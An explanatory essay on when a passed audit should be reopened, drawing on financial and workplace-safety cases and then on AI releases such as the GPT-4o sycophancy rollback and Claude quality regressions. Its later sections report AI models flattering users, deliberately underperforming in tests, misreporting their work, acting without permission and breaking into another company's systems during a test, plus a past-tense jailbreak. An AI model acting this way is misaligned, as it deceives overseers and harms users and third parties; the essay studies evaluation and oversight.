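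Financial auditors ran into this problem decades before safety auditors did, and they settled part of it.

### The stock that did not exist

F. Donald Coster, president of the large American drug company McKesson & Robbins, was really a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He ran a department that pretended to trade in crude drugs abroad. Time's *Trade Drug Mystery* reports that the department showed a healthy profit every year, which the company added to the inventory and unpaid customer bills on its books. By the end of 1937, according to Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*, fictitious inventory and bills made up more than 20% of the company's stated assets.

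The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had evidence beyond Coster's word. Five Canadian suppliers were supposedly holding the drugs, and the auditors later testified that these suppliers had posted confirmations of the stock directly to the auditors' own offices. They had also seen monthly statements from the firm supposedly holding the money. The papers agreed because the same small group of people was behind them. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, grew suspicious because the department's profits never turned into cash, and the fraud came to light in December 1938.

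The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered hearings that same month, and its *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarises the report that followed. The SEC concluded that the auditors had largely done what their profession required at the time, but had not been inquisitive enough about what they found. The profession had already changed its requirements in 1939, making it normal practice for auditors to watch companies count their stock.

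Some companies went further. According to Time, the directors of Schenley, a distiller, decided that accountants could not be expected to know much about whiskey and hired consulting engineers to inspect its $44 million of stock in person. This was reasonable, because an inspector who can't recognise what is in a barrel learns little by looking at it.

The requirement survives in *AS 2510*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. If other procedures haven't satisfied the auditor about the stock, tests of the accounting records alone are not enough, and the auditor must always make or watch some physical counts. An auditor who gives an opinion without observing the stock must justify that opinion. A company can use statistical sampling instead of counting everything if the auditor is satisfied that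 the sampling plan is valid and that the company applied it properly.

### How accountants rank evidence

PCAOB's *AS 1105* sets out more general principles. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. Applied to a factory's fire exit, the kinds of evidence in the standard might look like this:

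| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The manager says that the exit is always unlocked | Never enough by itself to show that a control works |
| Inspection of records | A signed log shows a check every morning | Depends on who filled in the log |
| Observation | The auditor watches a supervisor check the exit | Covers one moment, and the supervisor may behave differently with an auditor there |
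| Reperformance | The auditor pushes the door | Shows only that it opened that day |

The standard also states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. If a supervisor signs the log every morning without looking at the door, 300 signatures are no better evidence than one. The rule of three does not apply, because the supervisor could not have found a locked door on any of those mornings.

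Direct evidence can mislead too. In the early 1960s, inspectors checked a salad-oil company's storage tanks in New Jersey, which served as security for its loans. Many of the tanks contained mostly water with oil floating on top, but the inspectors found oil because they saw only the part of the contents that the company wanted them to see.

When evidence from two sources conflicts, PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. PCAOB doesn't specify which source should prevail, so this is what the previous section called a forced review. Accountants have settled that a direct check outranks documents, and that a contradiction requires more work. But they have no agreed way to audit something like good nursing, which can't be counted like stock in a warehouse.

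### Why people want fixed rules

Officials often prefer to assess a hospital by a fixed procedure rather than rely on the judgement of an experienced inspector who has visited it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that rules and numbers appeal most to people whose judgement others don't trust.

One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies had reasons to attack the Corps's projects, and over the following decades it responded by making its cost-benefit methods more uniform and explicit. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also calculated costs and benefits, but as members of a secure and respected elite they could use their figures with much more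 discretion.

A fixed rule gives an official grounds to refuse a powerful friend, and lets someone who loses check whether the official applied it properly. Suppose an inspector fails a factory because it "felt unsafe". The owner may suspect that a competitor paid for the result, and can't rule it out. If the inspector fails it because the exits are 70 centimetres wide and the rule requires 80, the owner can measure them.

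Porter's argument explains why people accept a number, but it doesn't show that the number is right. A rule can treat everyone alike and still measure the wrong thing. An organisation can let an inspector's bad feeling reopen an audit, but to keep the benefits of fixed rules, it should still base the final decision on something the owner can check.

### Auditing the controls instead of the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known case against audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described an "audit explosion" in Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, when methods from financial auditing spread to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors came to examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work more than the work itself.

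It makes sense to audit the systems of a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, because an outsider cannot judge each one. An auditor can find out in a day whether the hospital has a committee that reviews deaths, and if the committee works well, it will catch far more problems than the auditor could. But it is much easier to confirm that the committee exists, meets monthly and keeps minutes than to find out whether it notices bad care. Once the hospital knows what the auditor looks for, it has a reason to produce good minutes even if the committee misses bad care.

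Power thought that auditing could go wrong in two ways. In what he called decoupling, an organisation sets up a compliance department to deal with auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, as staff spend their time on whatever leaves a record. Both can produce a clean report, but they call for different remedies. An auditor would learn more about a decoupled organisation by talking to people outside the compliance department, but in a colonised one those people may also have come to think of good records as good work.

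Power also observed that when an audit fails, people rarely doubt auditing itself. They usually blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits. He argues mainly from examples, so his book doesn't show how often audits are empty. The cases that follow are also examples, and people know about them because they ended in disaster.

### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and early 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received terrible care. Staff left some of them in soiled sheets and put food and drink out of their reach. In the emergency department, receptionists without clinical training decided how urgently patients needed to see someone. Robert Francis, a barrister, led a public inquiry into why the bodies that oversaw the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had taken so long to act. His report of 2013 describes many signals, which conflicted:

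| Signal | What it indicated | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's declarations on national standards, and official ratings based largely on them | Acceptable care | Monitor, a regulator, granted the trust more independence in February 2008 |
| A mortality ratio of 127, published in April 2007 | 27% more deaths than expected | Managers blamed the way staff had recorded diagnoses |
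| Complaints from patients and relatives | Neglect on the wards | The trust dealt with them case by case, and relatives started a campaign in late 2007 |
| Reports from a nurse in the emergency department | Bullying and falsified waiting times | Managers did little |
| Alerts about high death rates for particular conditions | Possible failures in emergency care | The Healthcare Commission, another regulator, began an investigation in March 2008 |

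The mortality ratio therefore supported the complaints, while the ratings contradicted them. The ratings relied on what the trust said about its own systems, whereas the ratio was based on deaths. By the accountants' ranking, the ratio was better evidence because it was closer to the outcome and harder for the trust to adjust.

The managers' explanation was possible, and they could have tested it. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the expected number, multiplied by 100. The expected number depends on what staff record about patients' illnesses. If they leave out a patient's heart failure, the expected number is too low and the ratio too high. Suppose the expected number was 1,000 and 1,270 patients died. Incomplete records could explain the whole gap only if complete ones would raise the expected number by 27%. Independent coders could have recorded every illness in a random sample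 of patients' notes, then done the same at a few other hospitals, since all hospitals leave some illnesses out and only the difference between hospitals matters.

A high mortality ratio does not prove bad care either. Francis warned against using it to calculate how many patients had died unnecessarily, although newspapers did so. In 2015, Helen Hogan and colleagues published a review of the notes of 3,400 patients who had died in 34 English hospital trusts. Reviewers judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable, and this proportion was not significantly higher in trusts with higher mortality ratios. Reviewers often disagree about whether a death was avoidable, which makes a real link harder to detect, but the study is a good reason not to close a hospital because of its ratio. At Stafford, the ratio and the complaints together were more than enough reason to inspect the wards.

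Francis criticised a culture that gave more weight to good news about the service than to signs of trouble. NHS Providers' *Culture and problem sensing* describes the same temptation to take comfort in getting most things right.

### Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid during a restart. The level gauge showed the liquid falling when it was rising.

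BP made a similar mistake on a larger scale. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had misread its improving injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were managing the risk of explosions and leaks acceptably. Injury rates mostly count accidents such as falls and cuts, which a refinery can reduce with better boots and handrails while its pipes corrode. BP counted injuries accurately, but they were the wrong outcome for judging this risk. Major explosions are so rare that a refinery could go years without one even if the danger doubled, so BP needed to measure warning signs such as small leaks and overdue repairs.

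The workers had a better idea of the danger. In late 2004, the refinery's manager hired consultants to ask the staff about safety, and more than 1,000 people took part. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The workers were not predicting this particular accident, and frightened workers are not always right. But three people had died at the site in 2004 alone, and many of the workers used the equipment every day.

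The Baker panel found that BP's safety audits had concentrated on whether the required management systems were in place, and that the company did not seem to have used them to check whether those systems kept its operations safe. This closely matches Power's description. But auditors in 2003 did judge the refinery's equipment to be in poor condition, and the company was still under pressure to cut costs there the following year.

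An audit can fail to find a problem, or the organisation can fail to fix what it finds. Gyenes describes one case of each. In one, managers learned of findings that could have served as early warnings but did not act on them. In the other, an internal and an external audit of a chemical plant both missed the flaws that led to a major incident. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025) argue in *Problems in dealing with problems* that researchers have paid more attention to how an organisation's culture causes problems than to how it prevents people from correcting them. If people already know about a problem, reopening the audit will only produce the same finding. Somebody outside the chain of managers who ignored the problem needs the power to stop the work or pay for the repair.

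### Ali Enterprises

In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate after a local firm inspected the factory on its behalf. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows were barred and most of the exits were locked or blocked.

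A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson connected with extortion, and convicted two men. No auditor could have foreseen the arson, but fire exits have to work whatever starts the fire, and anyone could have checked them by trying to open them on an ordinary working day.

The certificate was indirect evidence. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, was thousands of miles away. A buyer who relied on the certificate was relying on RINA, which relied on the local firm, which relied on what it saw and read during its visit. The workers passed those doors every day and had the most direct evidence, but no safe way to challenge the certificate.

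Auditors also had a poor incentive to be strict, because a factory that pays for its own certificate can take its business elsewhere. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions made a legally binding agreement. Under it, independent engineers inspected the factories and published the results, and workers could complain directly and refuse unsafe work. A similar programme began in Pakistan in 2023.

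### What the findings of safety audits change

Three disasters cannot show how well audits usually work. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what an audit could have done but didn't, and found nine kinds of failure. Some audits had misjudged how serious a threat was or had not dealt properly with known problems that were getting worse. Others had concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. The worst had "failed silently" by missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

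These reports were all written after accidents, by people who knew the outcome. An audit that prevented an accident by getting a factory to unlock its doors would not appear in the sample, because there would have been nothing to investigate. The study therefore shows ways that audits can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

*Audit masquerade*, another 2024 paper by the same three researchers, avoided part of this problem by looking at what audits led to, whether or not an accident followed. It analysed 327 corrective actions, the changes an auditor tells an organisation to make. The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the research, describes the link between the audits and physical safety improvements as weak. Rewriting a procedure or completing a missing form counts as a corrective action, as does putting a guard on a machine. An organisation can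 therefore complete every action without making anyone safer.

Changing a document can be useful, since a clearer procedure for isolating a machine could save a life. But auditors can spot a missing signature more easily than a badly designed procedure, and a signature is also easier for managers to supply. Hospital investigations also tend to favour remedies that are easy to adopt. Among 731 solutions that hospital teams proposed after serious errors, the most common was training, at 20%. Reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15.2%, and the same types of error kept recurring.

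When asked whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends." National statistics don't settle the question. Wassenaar (2024) points out in *Twice as likely to die* that New Zealand has required company directors since 2016 to verify that their organisations manage safety properly, which they can do through audits. Yet workers there were about twice as likely to be killed as Australian workers between 2016 and 2022. This is weak evidence against audits, because the two countries have different industries and New Zealand's rate fell from 23.9 to 17.8 deaths per million people of working age over the period. Nobody can tell what the audits contributed without comparing similar firms that did and did not have them.

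A simple way to judge an audit is to sort its corrective actions into those that change the physical workplace or how people do the work, and those that change only documents. If nearly all of them change only documents, the next clean report is weak evidence that the organisation is working well.

### When the score improves and people cheat

Formal targets can still achieve something. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated English hospital trusts from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met targets, and managers of trusts with zero stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

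The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. Long waits for planned operations also became much rarer. Carol Propper and colleagues later found that long waits had fallen in England relative to Scotland, which did not have the same targets and penalties. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real and due to the policy.

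Gaming was also common, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock started only when they came in. Others brought in extra staff for the week in which the government measured waiting times. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

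Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and about a third of them had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. An auditor can detect this from the figures. Suppose a service reports that it reached 760 of 1,000 calls in time, including 170 in the eighth minute, but only 50 in the ninth. The number of calls shouldn't drop so suddenly just after the target. If we would expect about 110 calls in each of those minutes, staff have probably recorded about 60 ninth-minute calls as eighth-minute ones. In that case the service reached only about 700 calls in time, or about 70%, and missed its target.

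A paramedic who said that colleagues were changing the times and a minister who said that patients were being seen faster would both have been right. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government had made little effort to audit the figures. They suggested making the measurement less predictable, so that managers could not prepare for it. If the government had abandoned the targets because of the cheating, it might have lost the real improvement too. It would have done better to start timing when the ambulance arrived, measure follow-up appointments as well, and check the times at random.

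### Which observations should reopen a passed audit

A passed audit should not be open to challenge from every grumble, or nobody could rely on it. But an audit body or regulator should look again, whatever the score, when it learns of any of these:

- A specific condition that would have caused a fail if the auditor had seen it. "The exit on the second floor is locked during the night shift" is enough.
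- An outcome much worse than expected, such as a high mortality ratio. The organisation may have an innocent explanation, but someone independent should test it before anyone accepts it.
- A record that turns out to be false. The auditor should then also re-examine everything else that depends on the same people, as McKesson's auditors needed to do.
- The return of a problem that the organisation had reported as fixed.
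- Similar complaints from people who have had no contact with each other, even if each complaint is too vague to check.

A single general complaint, such as "managers here don't care about safety", should go into a log. The running count that could have exposed Harold Shipman is a suitable way to decide when there are too many such complaints.

#### Who should be able to trigger it

Anyone who can see the work, including contractors, patients and relatives, should be able to ask the audit body for a second look without going through the managers whose work is in question. *Culture follows structure*, from England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, argues that staff who stay silent may be adapting rationally to their surroundings. A garment worker who expects to lose her job for complaining has good reason to say nothing, so a lack of complaints from her factory is poor evidence that it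 is safe.

Neither the manager in question nor the auditor who awarded the pass should decide whether to reopen the audit, since either would be admitting a mistake by reopening it. A complaint should be able to trigger a second look, but nothing more. If a complaint alone could take away a factory's certificate, a rival could use one to harm the factory, and the fixed rules would no longer provide the protection that Porter described. But if a danger could kill people before anyone has time to check, the factory should stop the work in question until someone has checked.

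#### One complaint against many clean checks

If a factory has passed ten inspections and a worker then reports that the fire exits are locked during shifts, the number of passes matters less than whether the inspections could have found the locked exits.

Suppose that 10% of factories like this one lock their exits, that a worker reports it in 30% of those, and that 1% of the others get a false report. The report is then 30 times as likely if the exits are locked.

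If the inspectors announce their visits and managers always unlock the doors beforehand, the ten passes are not evidence about whether the exits are locked at other times. The odds that they are locked start at 1 to 9. The report multiplies those odds by 30, giving 30 to 9, or a probability of 77%.

Now suppose that the inspectors come without warning, and that each visit has an independent 20% chance of finding locked exits in a factory that locks them. The chance of missing them ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten passes reduce the probability that the exits are locked from 10% to about 1.2%, and the worker's report raises it to 26%. Even after ten good inspections, that easily justifies sending someone to try the doors.

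A vague complaint has much less effect. If 40% of dangerous factories and 20% of safe ones produce complaints about careless managers, one such complaint only doubles the odds that a factory is dangerous. After ten worthless inspections, the probability rises from 10% to 18%, and after ten good ones it rises from 1.2% to 2.3%.

These figures are invented, but an inspector can ask the same questions without any. If the complaint were true, would the earlier checks have found the problem? How often would someone make this complaint if it were false?

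#### How to close a complaint

A valid complaint can fail to expose a problem if the regulator follows it up poorly. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, handles some complaints by sending the employer a letter that asks it to investigate and reply. *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025), by the California State Auditor, reviewed 60 of the agency's case files and found deficiencies in how it enforced the rules. The auditor recommended that the agency obtain supporting documents from the employer before closing such a case, and that it not choose a letter over a visit simply because the person complaining wants to stay anonymous. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the auditor also asked the agency to record its reasons for not inspecting a site, and to consider the seriousness of the allegation and the employer's history as well as who complained.

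Documents are better evidence than an employer's assurance, but they are still indirect. A photograph of an open door doesn't show whether it was open yesterday. If the reported hazard could kill someone, the inspector should visit the site unannounced, at the time of day the complaint mentions, and speak to workers away from their managers. Wassenaar similarly recommends that auditors compare the documents with how people actually work. The inspector should then tell the person who complained what the visit found, because that person may know that the inspector checked the wrong door.

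An audit body should also make surprise visits to a random sample of organisations that have passed and about which nobody has complained. If 200 such visits find ten organisations with a serious fault, about 5% of those passes are wrong, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 9%. The audit body can then compare this rate with the rate it finds on visits prompted by complaints. If that rate is 30%, complaints are a good guide to where to look, but if it is also only 5%, inspectors would do as well by choosing sites at random.

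## AI systems that pass their tests while users report failures

The company that trains an AI model usually also chooses most of the tests, runs them, and decides whether a complaint is reason enough to look again. If users say that a model has got worse while its scores have stayed the same, the company holds nearly all the evidence that could show whether they are right.

### What a developer knows before and after release

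OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checked updates to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in the spring of 2025:

| Evidence | What it involves | Role in the decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and conversation | Weighed with the other results |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff spend time with the model and judge how it behaves | Advice |
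| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, plus questions on topics such as suicide | A fail blocks the release |
| Small user trial (A/B test) | A few users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Weighed with the other results |
| User reports | Ratings and complaints after release | Can lead to a rollback, which restores the previous version |

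Failing a safety test could stop a release, but OpenAI did not have to release a model that passed. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress, so a poor result would not normally stop a launch. Once a model had passed the safety tests, OpenAI usually gave more weight to the offline tests and the user trial than to the testers' impressions.

Anthropic's engineers similarly ran benchmarks and safety tests at the time, tried changes themselves, and released them to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic knew in August 2025 that online complaints were increasing, but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. In practice, a complaint had little influence until someone inside the company could confirm it.

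### A popular update that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

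Before the release, the offline tests had generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

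The user trial was a good way to measure how the update changed users' ratings, because an A/B test normally assigns people to versions at random, which avoids most of the errors that mislead doctors and programmers about their own results. But it measured approval, which is only a proxy for whether the model helps people. Suppose users approve of 70% of replies, including 70% of the 5% that are about personal decisions. If the new version flatters people in those replies and raises approval of them to 80%, overall approval rises to 70.5%. The harm would then appear in the trial as a benefit, and adding more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

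OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training the update. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether to release the update. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was not an independent check on the training.

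Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, sympathises with OpenAI's difficulty in deciding whether the testers' unease was enough reason to delay the launch. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimates that the company looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and says that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot work out how reliable a warning their unease was.

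The testers' concerns didn't have to be strong evidence to justify a pause. If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a few days' delay, a pause makes sense whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 5%. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, then had other people compare the old and new replies without knowing which was which. This check would have been justified even though the testers had misdiagnosed the problem.

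Lambert also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That describes this case well, but it would be a bad general rule. Doctors had many anecdotes in favour of vertebroplasty, and the programmers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster.

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

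This makes the testers' concerns a one-way override, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many testers have to object or who decides whether their objection is serious. Without a log of the objections and what came of them, managers could keep dismissing the testers, or the testers could hold up every change they disliked.

### Faults that the evaluations did not capture

Anthropic's case began with real complaints that were hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling. Three separate faults reduced the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025:

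| What went wrong | Began | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers meant for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model | Repairs from 4 to 18 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change to how models choose the next word exposed a fault in other software | 25–26 August | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Rollbacks from 4 September |

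The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

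The 0.8% figure is a share of requests, while the 30% figure is a share of users. Someone who heard only the first might have dismissed the complaints, and someone who heard only the second might have thought the tool hardly worked. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so we can roughly treat each session as all good or all bad. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, a person who started two sessions had a 1 − 0.84² ≈ 29% chance of getting at least one bad session.

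Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

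As calculated earlier, a normal-sized test could easily have missed a fault affecting 0.8% of requests. Test size explains the miss much less well at 16%. If we again assume that the fault cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% on affected requests, the score should have fallen by 6.4 points, which a test of 1,000 questions would usually detect. Either the fault did less damage to test questions than this, or the questions didn't reach the faulty servers. Anthropic's decision to start running evaluations continuously on its live systems suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

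The company had good reason to be cautious about the first few complaints, but much less reason to wait after negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change. Steady scores could not have shown that these users were wrong.

### Three changes to a programming tool

Seven months later, it happened again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026, each of which led to complaints that Claude had become less capable:

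| Change | In place | What Anthropic had found beforehand | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers and much shorter waits | Users preferred the better answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault in its reviews and tests | The program cleared it repeatedly instead of once |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | A later test showed a 3% drop |

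Anthropic's tests correctly showed that the first change would make answers slightly worse, but the company thought shorter waits were worth it. The users who said that Claude Code felt less intelligent were also right. They and Anthropic disagreed about how much quality to give up for speed, which more testing could not have resolved. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the new default, either because they were content or because they never looked. The company restored the higher setting after more customers complained.

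The second change contained a bug. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Some also complained that their usage allowance was running out too fast, and Anthropic believes the same bug caused this.

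Human reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. When staff couldn't reproduce the complaints, this was therefore much weaker evidence against them than staff might have thought. They needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

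The evidence about the third change is weaker. Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a company that runs enough evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is less likely because both models got worse, though both may have been tested on the same unrepresentative questions. Anthropic immediately removed the instruction to keep replies short, which was sensible because shorter replies were not worth even a modest risk of worse code.

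Users had first complained in early March, but neither Anthropic's tests nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Because the three changes affected different people at different times, the complaints looked like one vague decline. Anthropic could quickly confirm that its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected. Comparing groups of users in this way can narrow down the cause even when nobody can reproduce the fault.

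### Why developers discount complaints

These published cases cannot show how often users are right. A company publishes a long explanation when complaints turn out to be right, but it has little reason to publish one when an investigation finds nothing. This is partly why users look like very good judges in these cases.

Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. He thought the August 2025 episode notable because the decline was real, lasting 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. He gives no figures for how often such complaints are wrong, but a model could attract them without changing. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a million people each ask it five questions a day. Each day, about 320 of them will get five wrong answers in a row by chance alone. Some will conclude that the model has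 got worse, and people who read their posts may start noticing errors they would previously have ignored.

Willison also mentions Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't change a released model without changing its version number. That can be true without answering the complaint. In 2025 the fault was in the servers and the software that ran the models, and in 2026 it was in the settings and instructions around them. A developer who says that the model hasn't changed has checked only part of the system that users experience.

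The GPT-4o update shows the risk of trusting users too much. OpenAI released the sycophantic version mainly because users in the trial preferred it. Users can report that a conversation was pleasant, but they may not know whether the advice was good. Programmers' complaints are easier to check, because others can run the code and see whether it fails. Developers should therefore give more weight to users' reports of what happened than to how much users like the model.

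### The gap between tests and real use

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the fact that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and they describe three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to. For example, a model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut that wouldn't work elsewhere. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, which could hide a dangerous ability.

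A model can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. This is close to what happened with GPT-4o, and it suggests that a developer who makes a model friendlier should check whether it has also become less truthful. Another study found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies among more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that did well on benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues don't say how many replies were unsafe, so this is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is.

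Finally, testers can't think of everything users will do. Researchers got around some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from those that a known test would have caught if somebody had used it. Sycophancy in GPT-4o looks like the second kind, since OpenAI could have tested for it. A developer can add a missing test in days, but needs a new source of evidence, such as human review, for a failure that no test can detect.

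Bajaj also examined 36 verifiable public incidents and classed 53% as silent, meaning that the organisation's monitoring showed nothing unusual. The share among all failures is probably lower, because when monitoring works, staff may fix the problem before anyone outside hears of it.

### When the tests stopped a release

Developers should still take a bad test result seriously. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which assess whether a model follows people's intentions. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside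 tools when this could be unsafe.

The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, but according to Mint, OpenAI decided against launching this version publicly and chose to work on the safety of later ones.

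OpenAI was right to put the alignment test results first. An A/B test might well have favoured the model, because people who want a job done may like an assistant that doesn't keep asking for permission. They would be slower to notice that it had misreported what it did. Users who believe a false report won't complain about it, so a formal test can be better evidence about deception than the satisfaction of thousands of users.

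The decision also shows how much OpenAI's rules had changed. In April 2025, it used deception tests mostly to track progress, but by September 2026, poor results on deception helped stop a major release.

Nobody can check directly whether the decision prevented harm, since the public never used the model. The same problem arises with defendants whom a judge detains. However, OpenAI had already seen what agents could do when they exceeded their instructions. In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company then paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. The incident could not show how often agents would behave this way, but it was a good reason to set a stricter pass mark, which OpenAI could then apply to models that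 had not yet caused trouble.

### How an incident changes an earlier verdict

Some developers and regulators have written rules for what happens when a model causes trouble after passing its tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the most serious risks, including any that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Before release, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If it later has reasonable grounds to think the reasoning no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident, it reassesses the risks and updates its report on the model. This commitment applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act.

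Under this rule, an incident reopens the verdict but doesn't automatically reverse it, much as a worker's report of a locked fire exit should reopen an audit. OpenAI accepts that a user's support ticket, an employee or the press may provide the first sign of an incident. It also says it bases its verdicts on all the available evidence, so a model that passes its tests can still fail overall.

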